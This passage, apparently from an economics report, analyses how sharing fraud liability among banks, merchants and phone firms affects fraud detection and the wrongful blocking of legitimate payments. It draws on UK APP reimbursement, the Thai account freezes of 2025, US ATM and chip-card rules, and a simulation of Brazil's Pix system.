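Banks need to be charged for fraud losses mainly because thieves don't reliably repay what they steal, but some intermediaries can't pay either. Kornhauser notes that one reason for joint and several liability is to make one wrongdoer insure the victim against another's insolvency.

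That insurance can backfire. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted frauds of £800 each, detection costs are the same as before, and one of the two firms has no assets and makes no effort to detect fraud. Under joint and several liability, the other firm owes the full loss from every fraud that gets through. It minimizes its total cost by catching 80% of the frauds, and spends £480,000 on effort and liability combined. If it owed only half of each loss, it would catch 40%, at a total cost of £320,000.

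If this second firm has assets of £400,000, joint and several liability will bankrupt it however hard it tries, so it has no financial reason to try, and all 1,000 frauds get through. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads the other to act as if it were insolvent too. If the second firm owes only half, it can survive by making an effort, and it stops 400 of the frauds. With assets above £480,000, it stops more fraud under joint and several liability. Below £320,000, it makes no effort under either rule.

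A solvent bank might also protect itself by refusing payments to customers of small firms that look likely to fail. Those customers would then have more payments blocked for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour.

Joint and several liability can raise a firm's expected loss even when every firm is solvent. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally blameworthy defendants, with a 50% chance of success against each. If each pays only its own share, each expects to lose $25. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $100 by winning against either defendant. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one win is 75%, so each defendant expects to lose $37.50. Their expected loss doesn't rise if the two claims always succeed or fail together. The ombudsman judged ClearBank and HSBC on largely different facts, so their situation is closer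 to the independent case.

### An experiment on moving the penalty

Moving part of a penalty from one party to another weakens the first party's incentive to avoid it and strengthens the second's. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, tested this with 248 people at the University of Adelaide. Each team had a contestant and a manager, and two teams competed over 20 rounds for shares of a 90-token prize in each round. Both members chose whether the team should cheat, and a computer randomly picked one member's choice. Cheating made the contestant's effort twice as effective, but a team that cheated had a one-in-four chance of paying a fine.

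Under individual liability, the contestant paid the whole fine. Under joint liability, the contestant paid two-thirds and the manager one-third, which matched their shares of the prize.

Joint liability makes cheating less attractive to managers and more attractive to contestants, and in theory the size of the fine determines which effect is stronger. Let δ be the factor by which cheating multiplies the value of effort. Joint liability can reduce cheating only if the expected fine, as a share of the prize, is above (δ − 1)/(2(δ + 1)). With δ = 2, that is one-sixth of the prize, or a fine of 60 tokens. If the fine is somewhat lower, joint liability never reduces cheating, and some ways of dividing the fine increase it. Wu and Bayer tested fines above and below this threshold.

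| Fine | Liability | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Individual | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| 65 | Joint | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| 55 | Individual | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 55 | Joint | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

With the high fine, joint liability reduced cheating, but the evidence is fairly weak. The effect appeared only in the last ten rounds, with an estimated gap of 11 percentage points (p = 0.073). The evidence is clearer that joint liability increased the number of teams in which neither member wanted to cheat.

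Wu and Bayer then tried a fine of 40, where theory predicted that joint liability would raise cheating from 50% to 100%. The observed rates were 58% under individual liability and 63% under joint liability, which was not a statistically significant difference. Managers cheated less once they bore any of the fine, even when their share was too small to make cheating unprofitable for them.

Contestants cheated more when someone else took on part of their fine, and this may carry over to banks. A sending bank could become less careful when the receiving bank takes on half the loss. The managers' behaviour offers some hope that the receiving bank would respond even to a modest share. The cheating rates themselves are weak evidence about fraud, because banks do not choose whether a fraud takes place.

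### False positives add up

When more firms have money at stake, they usually run more filters, and an honest customer has to get past all of them. Suppose a phone company, a sending bank and a receiving bank each run a filter that wrongly stops 2% of honest customers, and that their errors are independent. Then 94.1% of honest customers (0.98³) get past all three filters, which together stop the other 5.9%.

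If each filter also catches 40% of the frauds that reach it, the results for 100,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent, are as follows.

| Number of filters | Frauds caught | Honest customers stopped | Honest customers stopped per fraud caught by the last filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 1,998 | 50 |
| Two | 64 | 3,956 | 82 |
| Three | 78 | 5,875 | 133 |

Each additional filter has fewer frauds left to catch but almost as many honest customers to block by mistake. To keep the total share of honest customers blocked at 2%, each of the three firms would have to cut its own rate to about 0.67%. No firm has much reason to do this, because its own rate looks the same no matter how many other filters customers face.

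In practice, the systems' errors overlap. If all three flag the same unusual customers, the total is closer to 2%, but those customers will find it hard to get a transaction approved. Someone with a new account and a foreign phone number might fail every check for much the same reason.

Firms can also push each other into taking too much care. Guttel argues that under shared liability, one party's excessive precautions can increase the others' exposure, which makes it worthwhile for them to take precautions they otherwise wouldn't need. Something similar could happen if one bank blocks every unusual payment and criminals move to its competitors, which then tighten their own rules. Guttel proposes an "excessive-care defense" under which a firm facing a fault rule would owe nothing if it could show that the precaution it skipped became worthwhile only because others had taken too much care.

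### Firms that hold back what they know

Three firms that pooled their information could in principle run one good filter instead of three poor ones. Sharing the loss gives them some reason to do so. If a receiving bank's warning about a mule account prevents a £1,000 fraud, the bank saves £500 under an equal split but nothing if the sending bank alone is liable. UK firms have had the equal-split incentive since October 2024.

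In the model by Ni and colleagues, a bank that reports a high risk may lose customers, face an expensive investigation and reveal something useful to its competitors. Because the reporting bank bears these harms while every bank in the network benefits, each has a reason to understate what it knows. Requiring banks by law to send reports is much easier than making sure the reports are honest.

In the simulations, mandatory sharing without rewards for accuracy achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% for banks working alone and 87% with rewards. Voluntary sharing reached 62%, although two of the seven participants (national markets standing in for banks) stayed out. According to the theory, sharing without the right incentives can leave everyone worse off than no sharing, but this did not happen in the simulations.

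Compared with separate systems, even honest sharing raised false alarms from 2.8% to 5.7% of legitimate transactions, though it cut the share of illicit transactions missed from 21.9% to 10.4%. About 0.42% of the artificial transactions were illicit, so in every 100,000 transactions, honest sharing would catch about 48 more illicit ones and wrongly flag about 2,900 more legitimate ones. An appendix gives a lower false-alarm rate of 3.8% for the full network, with nearly the same rate of misses, which would mean about 1,000 more false alarms instead of 2,900. The pooled system was better overall at ranking transactions by risk, so a higher threshold for flagging might have avoided many of these false alarms and still caught more illicit transactions than the separate systems did.

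## Legitimate payments stopped and accounts frozen

Frontier Economics found that APP fraud in the UK fell by £73 million in the first year of the equal split, but nobody knows how many legitimate payments banks stopped in that time. Firms gave Frontier no comparable data on how often they held payments, how many legitimate payments they delayed, or how often their alarms were false, so it could describe the kinds of disruption that had increased but not estimate their scale.

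The gap is older than the rule. When the regulator consulted on compulsory reimbursement in 2022, 25 respondents urged it to take more account of delayed and declined payments. None of them estimated the harm or suggested a way to measure it, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). Yet a bank that holds a payment, phones the customer and then releases it has a record of a probable false positive. Firms could count these if a regulator told them to. (A few would be real frauds, since criminals coach victims on what to tell the bank.)

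### What UK firms changed

Six of the 12 firms that had stayed out of the voluntary reimbursement code told Frontier they had introduced or changed payment delays since April 2023, compared with two of the 11 firms inside it. The blocking rule predicts a gap in this direction because compulsory reimbursement raised liability more for firms outside the code, which had generally repaid less of their customers' losses.

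But with so few firms, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Frontier also used its own judgement to sort the firms' written answers into categories. And firms in the code may have reported few new delays because they were already delaying payments.

One firm outside the code said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Some firms went further and restricted whole types of payment. One capped the value of cryptocurrency and international payments, after earlier resisting such "blunt restrictions". Others stopped payments to crypto exchanges because they were unsure whether the reimbursement rule covered those payments. Frontier lists them as outside the rule, so the firms may have been protecting themselves from a liability they did not have. They may also have been protecting their customers, who have no right to a refund under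 the rule if they lose money this way.

Another firm concentrated its checks on older customers with large balances and people less comfortable with technology. This spares most customers extra checks, but an honest pensioner will face more questions than an honest thirty-year-old. In *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023), the Payment Systems Regulator had already accepted that firms might stop more genuine payments and that some groups protected by equality law might bear more of the burden. It called some extra friction "an acceptable price" for preventing fraud.

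The most detailed complaints concern open banking, which lets a shopper pay a merchant by bank transfer instead of by card. One company showed Frontier payments that took the customer through six to 16 screens. It also reported that the share of shoppers who completed a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank started requiring a card reader for the first payment to a merchant. In another case, a bank locked a customer out of online banking after a £13 purchase.

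These examples come from a company that would benefit from fewer checks, and its overall completion rate had been fairly stable since June 2025. But a payment firm gave a plausible reason for heavy-handed controls. In open-banking payments, it cannot see some of the warning signs it relies on for ordinary transfers. A firm with less information can reduce its fraud losses only by stopping more people's payments.

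Other evidence is more reassuring. One firm said it held more payments when the policy began, but had since become quicker at resolving them and now flagged fewer genuine payments. Published figures from many firms showing the same trend would be good evidence that accuracy was improving. The Financial Ombudsman Service also reported relatively few complaints about delays, but this is weaker evidence because a customer whose payment arrives a day late has little reason to complain formally.

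The number of payments sent through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, grew by 12% in the first year and their value by 8%. This growth is very weak evidence about how often banks stopped legitimate payments, because if they wrongly stopped one payment in 5,000, nobody would notice the effect on a total growing by 12%.

Delays can do more damage to businesses. Their payments tend to be larger, and a held payment may leave staff unpaid or stall a property sale. One firm outside the code told Frontier that it felt trapped between the risk of fraud and the anger of an employer that could not pay its staff.

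Firms also froze suspected mule accounts, closed some accounts, and tightened checks on new customers. A consumer organisation described the effect of freezes and delays on a fraud victim who had very limited mobility and relied on online banking. Frontier concluded that the risk of honest people losing their accounts was limited, partly because several larger firms expected little change. But larger firms tended to have mature controls already, so their answers are a poor guide to what smaller ones will do. One firm in the code acknowledged that it might close some customers' accounts, but said it did not make these decisions automatically.

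### More time to hold a payment

Before 30 October 2024, the law required a UK bank to credit the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, even if it suspected fraud. If it couldn't resolve its suspicions by then, it had to either refuse the payment or let it through. Since that date, it has been able to take up to three more business days.

RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the committee that checks the British government's impact assessments, sets out two conditions for delaying a payment. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the extra time to contact the payer or get information from someone else who could help. On their face, these conditions rule out delaying every payment of a certain type.

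Wrongly holding a payment for a short time costs much less than wrongly refusing it. If a wrong stop costs society £2 instead of £20, the risk of fraud needed to justify stopping a payment falls to about a tenth. A bank that holds more payments is therefore not necessarily over-blocking. The hold also gives the bank time to phone the customer, and it can learn something from the call that its computer system could not detect.

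The Treasury estimated the net benefit of the change at £87.7 million. Firms would gain £86.3 million of this by repaying fewer victims, and customers would save £1.4 million in excess fees, the part of a loss (up to £100) that a bank can decline to repay. The Treasury subtracted nothing for delays to legitimate payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee sent back the first version of the assessment, partly because it ignored the effect on businesses that make payments. The revised version discussed that effect, but the committee rated its plan for monitoring the law as weak.

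The law took effect only 23 days after the equal split, which makes the UK evidence harder to interpret. Any rise in delays after October 2024 could be due to the liability, the new power or both. The two probably reinforced each other, since liability gave firms a reason to hold payments and the law let them hold payments for longer.

### How many wrong stops would cancel the benefit

Frontier Economics estimated that the UK's policies on APP fraud, including the equal split, brought a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. It reached this figure by subtracting £44 million to £56 million of extra costs to firms from a £73 million fall in fraud. The calculation leaves out the cost of delays to customers.

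If each wrong stop costs £20, as in the earlier example, between 850,000 and 1.45 million extra wrong stops a year would cancel the benefit. Frontier counted about 34,800 fewer scams a year, so the break-even point is 24 to 42 extra wrong stops for each scam avoided.

The Treasury's figures imply about 6.8 billion payments a year, so the break-even point is only 0.013% to 0.021% of all payments, or between one in 8,000 and one in 4,700. The 6.8 billion may include payments made outside Faster Payments. If Faster Payments carried 5 billion of them, the range would be 0.017% to 0.029%.

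Banks' systems could easily make that many mistakes. UK Finance estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments a year might trigger a fraud alert, and the Treasury's best estimate works out at about 8.2 million. Wrongly stopping extra payments equal to 10% to 18% of those alerts would cancel the benefit. These estimates are rough, and a spreadsheet error had earlier put the range at 16 million to 27 million. An alert also does not always stop a payment.

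The regulator had forecast the cost of delays before the rule began. With no data from firms, it assumed that they would delay 10, 20 or 30 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, and it calculated the cost of each delay as the interest on the money. In the middle case, £500 million of fraud meant £10 billion of delayed legitimate payments, on which three working days' interest at 8% a year came to £9.6 million. The estimates ranged from £2 million to £30 million a year, and the regulator later narrowed this to £6 million to £25 million.

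In the middle case, delaying a payment of £1,110, the average for APP fraud in 2025, costs about £1.07. This is far less than £20, and the difference determines whether the policy was worth having. The table applies the regulator's three ratios to the roughly 35,000 fraudulent payments a month that Frontier counted after the rule took effect, assuming that delayed payments are about the same size as fraudulent ones.

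| Legitimate payments delayed per fraud | Delayed payments a year | Total cost at £20 each | Cost per delay that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 million | £84 million | £4.05 to £6.90 |
| 20 | 8.4 million | £168 million | £2.02 to £3.45 |
| 30 | 12.6 million | £252 million | £1.35 to £2.30 |

At £20 per delay, the policy does more harm than good in every row. At £1, it comes out ahead in every row.

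The average cost of a delay is hard to estimate because a few delays may cause most of the harm. If 99 delays in 100 cost £1 each and the hundredth costs £1,000 because a house purchase falls through, the average is about £11. On the other hand, the regulator thought a typical delay was much shorter than the two to five working days it had assumed, and many delays carry no financial penalty.

Fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover, and some first-year scams had not yet come to light when Frontier collected its data. Including both lowers Frontier's estimate to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. If each wrongly stopped payment cost £20, 400,000 of them would cancel even the £8 million gain. But Frontier also thinks fraud would have grown without the policy, which would make the real benefit larger, and it put no monetary value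 on the distress victims were spared.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policies for December 2026. If the regulator required firms to report each payment they held, how long they held it and what they found, it could replace most of these assumptions with data.

### The Thai account freezes

A frozen account does far more harm than a late payment. In September 2025, account freezes in Thailand disrupted trade even for people whose own accounts stayed open.

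On 12 April 2025, Thailand published an amendment to its emergency decree on technology crime, and it took effect the next day. The amendment makes banks, phone companies and social media platforms jointly accountable for victims' losses. *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree On Technology Crime* (2025), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, explains that a business can escape liability by proving it met its regulator's standards. The rule is therefore closer to liability for fault than to the UK's equal split.

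The same amendment removed the decree's detailed procedures for suspending transactions and left each regulator to impose its own requirements. It also allowed a new crime-prevention centre to send banks the names of people linked to suspected technology crime. A bank that receives a name must suspend that person's account.

By September, the centre and the banks were tracing stolen money through more accounts than before so they could freeze it and return it to victims. The wider search also led them to suspend more accounts, according to The Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025).

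Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor at the Bank of Thailand, explained the wider search in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). Victims took about 20 hours on average to realise they had been cheated and report it, and by then the criminals had moved the money and spent some of it. The authorities therefore froze every account the money had reached, which could include that of a shop where a thief had bought something.

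Complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, and people queued at cash machines. A pork satay seller in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken rice shop in Chanthaburi put up notices refusing bank transfers. Market vendors in Surin were also worried but kept accepting QR-code payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash.

A count of wrongly frozen accounts would miss much of this harm. The satay seller lost sales because of fear of a freeze, as did anyone whose customers had no cash. The Bank of Thailand later blamed the same fear for unusually high cash withdrawals that month, but said payment habits had returned to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

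The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reported that banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Officials said this was not a significant increase, which is hard to reconcile with Daranee's statement a day earlier that the wider search had led to more suspensions. The count also ends before the weekend when complaints surged. With more than 1,000 new fraud cases a day, 10,000 accounts in five days is fewer than two per case. Most money trails must have been short, although a few may have run through many shops.

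### Why a 10% release rate is not an error rate

Officials said that only about 10% of the appeals they reviewed succeeded. In one review of just over 100 cases, banks unblocked 11 accounts. Separately, more than 1,300 people had asked the centre to unblock their accounts, but only 300 had supplied the necessary information, and about 10% of those 300 succeeded. These figures don't show that nine freezes in ten were correct, because they cover only the appeals that were reviewed.

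Appeal figures can't show what share of frozen accounts belong to innocent people, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose accounts are frozen. Professional mules may see no point in appealing, which would make the innocent share look too high. But an honest stallholder may not know how to appeal or may give up, which would make it look too low.

About 1,000 of the 1,300 people who asked for help never got as far as a decision. The share of innocent people among the 1,300 could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, if none of those 1,000 was innocent, to 79%, if all of them were.

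The result also depends on how reviewers decided who was innocent. They refused most appeals because the account had a direct link to the stolen money or because its activity looked like a mule's. But a restaurant where a thief spent stolen money also has a direct link to it. If reviewers treated that link as proof of guilt, they turned down some innocent people.

Even a perfect review of all 10,000 accounts would show only what share of the freezes were mistakes, not the usual false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent account holders whose accounts get frozen. That rate would be tiny in a country with so many ordinary accounts, even if half of the freezes were wrong.

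### Liability or freezing orders

Shared liability probably caused only a small part of the rise in account suspensions in Thailand. The amendment had been in force for five months when the complaints began, and the Bank of Thailand attributed the extra suspensions to the wider search for stolen money. A bank that receives a name from the centre has to suspend the account whether or not it would be liable for the victim's loss. The bank does not judge the risk, so the blocking rule does not apply.

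Liability could still have added some pressure. A bank that was slow to freeze an account might fall short of its regulator's standards and have to compensate the victim. The liability that Tilleke & Gibbins describe covers losses from crime, so it gives a bank no similar reason to avoid freezing the wrong account. The banks also helped widen the search, and some may have done so partly to protect themselves. One way to find out would be to compare the accounts that banks froze on their own initiative with those they froze on instruction, before and after April 2025.

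Thailand therefore offers better evidence about freezes decided on by people who lose little from them than about joint liability. A police officer or official who wrongly adds a noodle seller's name to a list does not lose the seller's takings for the day. That would be equally true if only one bank, or no bank, were liable for fraud.

### Partial holds and faster appeals

The repairs that Thai officials announced on 15 September did not change who was liable. They mainly made each mistake less costly. Banks would hold only the suspect sum and leave the rest of the account usable. They would tell customers about a hold by text or through their banking app on the same night. If a customer turned out to have no link to fraud, the bank would lift the hold within four hours, or one working day at most, where the process had previously taken three to seven days. (Khaosod English reported a limit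 of two hours, with reviews at 11am, 3pm and 7pm.)

Suppose a stallholder has 50,000 baht in the bank and a thief pays 300 baht of stolen money for lunch. A full freeze ties up 50,000 baht, while a partial hold ties up 300. The fraud victim is no worse off under the partial hold, because only 300 baht of the balance came from the fraud. Partial holds therefore make false positives much less harmful, even if the bank gets no better at telling thieves from innocent account holders.

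A partial hold works less well on a real mule account. If the bank holds only the money from the first reported fraud, the account can keep receiving money from other victims. A full freeze makes more sense for the account that first received the stolen money, where the evidence is usually strongest, and a partial hold makes more sense for accounts that received it later. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the top civil servant at Thailand's digital economy ministry, said the measure had only ever held the suspect sum, but shopkeepers said their accounts had been frozen without warning.

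Appeals shorten wrongful freezes but do not prevent them, and they help only people who know about the freeze and can supply the right documents. About three-quarters of those who contacted the Thai centre had not managed to supply them. Automatic release avoids this problem. The Bank of Thailand said it was developing a system to find and unblock innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint, and that it expected the system to be working within a week. A time limit also gives some protection. Officials said a hold would end after seven days unless police found evidence to justify a full seizure.

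Fast appeals carry a risk because money mules can appeal too. If a reviewer with two hours to decide wrongly unfreezes a mule's account, the money will probably be gone by evening. But each successful appeal also identifies a mistaken freeze, which the bank can use to improve its detection system. UK banks could learn in the same way from payments they hold and then release.

Thailand has since tried to make detection more precise. Guidelines that took effect on 17 December 2025 require banks to classify customers by their risk of owning a mule account or becoming a fraud victim, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025). Banks must also share information promptly and set clear time limits for helping customers affected by fraud. Better information could spare many honest people a freeze. But the stallholder who sold lunch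 to a thief could get a high-risk rating that lasts much longer than the hold on the 300 baht. How long it lasts will depend on how well banks meet the guidelines' requirement to keep ratings up to date.

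## Card, cash-machine and instant-payment rules that place the loss differently

Britain and Thailand changed liability for fraud at about the same time as their rules on holding payments or freezing accounts, so the effects are hard to separate. Older payment rules offer cleaner comparisons. In the early 1990s, for example, British and American cash machines worked in much the same way, but the loss from a disputed withdrawal usually fell on the customer in Britain and on the bank in the United States.

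### Disputed cash withdrawals

An American court believed a customer who said she had not made a withdrawal, rather than the bank's experts, who said she must have. The US Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed transaction unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks had no such duty, and they told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

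Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes how this stopped British banks from learning about their own failures. When a bank employee stole a card and PIN, the withdrawals usually took place near the victim's home. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter disputed withdrawals around the country, so a local withdrawal had to be the customer's fault. Thefts by their own staff therefore made them more confident that their systems were sound. They also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud.

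In June 1992 a British minister said errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a court case brought by hundreds of customers, that figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson's best guess was one in 10,000, or 300 a day.

The American rule has a cost too, because some customers lie to get a refund. Anderson puts this at about $15,000 a year for the average US bank. He also credits the rule with promoting security technology such as encryption and video. A camera, for example, helps the bank catch thieves and dishonest claimants, and it spares honest customers an accusation.

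It is much less clear that American banks spent more on security overall. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centres had installed the recommended hardware for protecting PINs by late 1990. British banks could also spend money on security without making customers safer. Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems serve at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk. A bank that can call its PIN system infallible can more easily blame the customer.

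Anderson worked for the customers suing the banks. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and studied victims' statements. These sources are good evidence of how thefts happened and how banks treated complaints, but they don't provide matched fraud rates for the two countries. The comparison makes it plausible that liability improved security, but doesn't show by how much.

Tyler Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, tried to extend the argument using complaints to the FBI. In 2023, people reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually are not. Since 2021, the first total had fallen 31% and the second had risen 72%.

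The gap is probably much smaller than it looks. A victim whose bank has refunded the money has little reason to complain to the FBI. The FBI's 2023 figure for credit card and cheque fraud was only $174 million, whereas *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) puts fraudulent card payments at about $7.5 billion in 2016. The crimes also differ in ways that have nothing to do with liability. A thief with a stolen card often behaves differently from its owner, while the victim of an investment scam sends the money personally. Investment fraud accounts for about 65% of the rise in losses for which intermediaries were usually not liable.

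Moore's experience as a victim is better evidence of what a firm does when it has nothing at stake. He sent $789.99 to a scammer through PayPal and opened a dispute the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had authorised the payment. The payment took about another 31 hours to clear, but PayPal did not suggest that he call his bank. Neither PayPal nor his bank reimbursed him.

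### Counterfeit cards after October 2015

A chip card generates a new code for each purchase, which makes it far harder to copy than a magnetic stripe card. But it protects a payment only if the bank has issued one and the shop has a terminal that can read the chip. This is close to the weakest-link case described earlier.

From 1 October 2015, US card networks put the loss from counterfeit cards on a merchant that had no chip terminal if the customer's card had a chip. The card issuer, usually the customer's bank, remained liable if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to install chip terminals. This is a fault rule with an unusually simple standard, since it depends on whether the shop's terminal reads chips and requires no estimate of what share of frauds the shop ought to catch.

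Chip adoption in the United States was fast. Gerdes and colleagues found that chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person transactions on both credit cards and ordinary debit cards used a chip, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) by Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Other countries reached higher shares, often through government mandates, so moving liability isn't the only way to get chips adopted.

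The effect on counterfeit fraud depended on the type of debit network. Some, such as STAR and NYCE, began as cash-machine networks and traditionally ask for a PIN. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked for a signature, but dropped the signature in 2018.

| Counterfeit debit fraud per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
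| Networks that traditionally use a signature | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |

Both types of network moved liability on the same date, so the rule alone cannot explain why counterfeit fraud fell by almost half on one and ended slightly higher on the other. PINs may be part of the answer. Fraud with lost or stolen cards also rose much more on the signature networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. (Hayashi had to estimate how much of the US spending took place in person, and her fraud data come from larger issuers.)

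Criminals also got around the chip by copying the magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal fell back to reading the stripe. The issuer is generally liable for these payments, but if it refused them all, honest customers with worn-out chips would be unable to pay. So although chips had made detection more accurate, the issuer still had to choose a blocking threshold for payments the chip could not verify.

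Some fraud seems to have moved online. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by $400 million but barely changed as a share of spending.

Online shopping was growing anyway, so that does not by itself show that criminals switched targets. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in the rate of online debit fraud after 2015. On the signature networks, the rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before chips arrived and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. She suggests that criminals had little need to switch because in-person fraud was still easy, and that US merchants already had fairly good online defences.

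The rule moved losses to merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change, and expected that share to fall as more of them installed chip terminals. It did not fall on the signature networks. In 2021, merchants still lost 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending, compared with 4.3 cents for issuers.

Customers also ended up paying more, which nobody had planned. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* shows how debit card fraud losses at larger issuers were divided.

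| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Hayashi found no change between 2011 and 2021 in the rules that protect cardholders. Customers may have become slower to report fraud, or issuers may have become stricter about refunds, and she could not tell which. If issuers did become stricter, they could reduce their losses by rejecting more claims, as British banks had done with cash machines, as well as by detecting more fraud and blocking more payments.

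### Online merchants and the good orders they reject

Merchants bore 65.1% of losses from online and other remote debit fraud in 2023. An online shop that ships a television to a thief usually loses the television and has to return the money to the real cardholder. Shops therefore have a reason to reject suspicious orders, some of which come from honest customers.

Most published estimates of how many good orders merchants reject come from companies that sell fraud-screening tools, and high estimates help them sell. Central bank data can't replace these estimates because Gerdes and colleagues counted only fraudulent payments that had cleared and settled, which excludes every order the shop or the issuer refused. To measure its error rate, a merchant could accept a small random sample of the orders it would normally reject and see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

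The average remote debit payment was $63.96 in 2023. If the merchant's margin is 30%, a good order of that size earns it $19.19 and a fraudulent one costs it $44.77 in lost goods. Under the blocking rule, ignoring fees, the merchant should reject the order only if the probability of fraud is above 30%. This threshold equals the profit margin, so a shop with a 5% margin should reject orders above 5%, while a software seller with a 90% margin should accept nearly all orders.

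A card issuer in the same position would refuse payments at a much lower risk of fraud. Larger issuers earned an average fee of about 22 cents on a debit payment over the signature networks. If the issuer bore the whole $63.96 loss and cared only about the fee, it would refuse any payment with more than a 0.34% chance of fraud. To match the merchant's 30% threshold, it would have to expect each wrong refusal to cost it about $27 in lost business. It might well lose that much if the customer switched to another card, but many customers will just try again.

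Merchants can sometimes shift the loss to the issuer by using 3D Secure, which asks online shoppers for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint. If the payment still turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer is liable instead of the merchant. The extra check may improve accuracy, but it also gives the final decision to the issuer, which earns very little from approving a payment. Issuers could therefore reject more payments as merchants reject fewer. 3D Secure is common in Europe and Australia but less so in the United States. Hayashi's data cover only fraud losses, so they cannot show whether honest shoppers are better off.

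### Brazil's refunds and a simulated review team

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, handled 5.94 billion payments a month in 2025. Payments settle in seconds, and the sending bank can't reverse them. A fraud victim can request a refund through a mechanism known as MED. The receiving bank then blocks whatever is left in the recipient's account and returns it if the claim succeeds. The victim generally bears the rest of the loss unless a court or the bank decides otherwise.

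Usually very little money is left to return. In 2025 the mechanism returned 9% of the value of the claims that banks accepted. In a case from the central bank's training material, criminals took R$863,000 from five victims and moved it through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The money left the first accounts within two to four minutes.

Most of the protection therefore has to come before the payment settles. A sending bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, and if nobody has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated Pix to study what happens when a bank has more alerts than its analysts can review. They fitted the model, which has about 1.08 million accounts, to 2025 central bank data. All the results below are simulated.

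The study compared four policies. The first lets every payment through. The second sends the riskiest payments to analysts, up to an hourly limit. The third also sends risky payments to analysts, but automatically blocks those with the highest risk scores. The fourth raises the score needed to trigger an alert as the queue gets longer.

| Policy | Victims' money lost with six analysts | Victims' money lost with three analysts | Legitimate payments refused in 20 days with six analysts |
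|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0 |
| Review up to an hourly limit | 40.8% | 52.7% | 240 |
| Review, and block the highest scores | 12.1% | 32.0% | 404 |
| Review fewer payments when the queue is long | 22.1% | 31.4% | 302 |

Automatic blocking works best with six analysts, but with three it loses its advantage over the policy that responds to the queue, because 77% of its alerts expire before anyone looks at them. An exploratory test with four analysts suggested that the policy that responds to the queue might be better, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

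Shift timing mattered almost as much as team size. When the bank spread the same working hours evenly over the day instead of matching them to the number of alerts, the share that expired under the blocking policy rose from 2% to 52%.

Under the blocking policy, the bank refused 404 legitimate payments with six analysts and 127 with three. The number fell because analysts made most of the wrong refusals and the smaller team reviewed fewer payments, not because the bank had become more accurate. Judging the bank by its false positives alone would therefore have rewarded it for halving its fraud team.

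Who pays for fraud affects whether the bank hires those analysts. The simulated victims had about R$3.25 million at stake over the 20 days, so going from three analysts to six under the blocking policy saved them about R$650,000. Under the refund mechanism, the sending bank gets none of that saving. A bank liable for half the loss would gain about R$325,000, which it could set against the analysts' wages.

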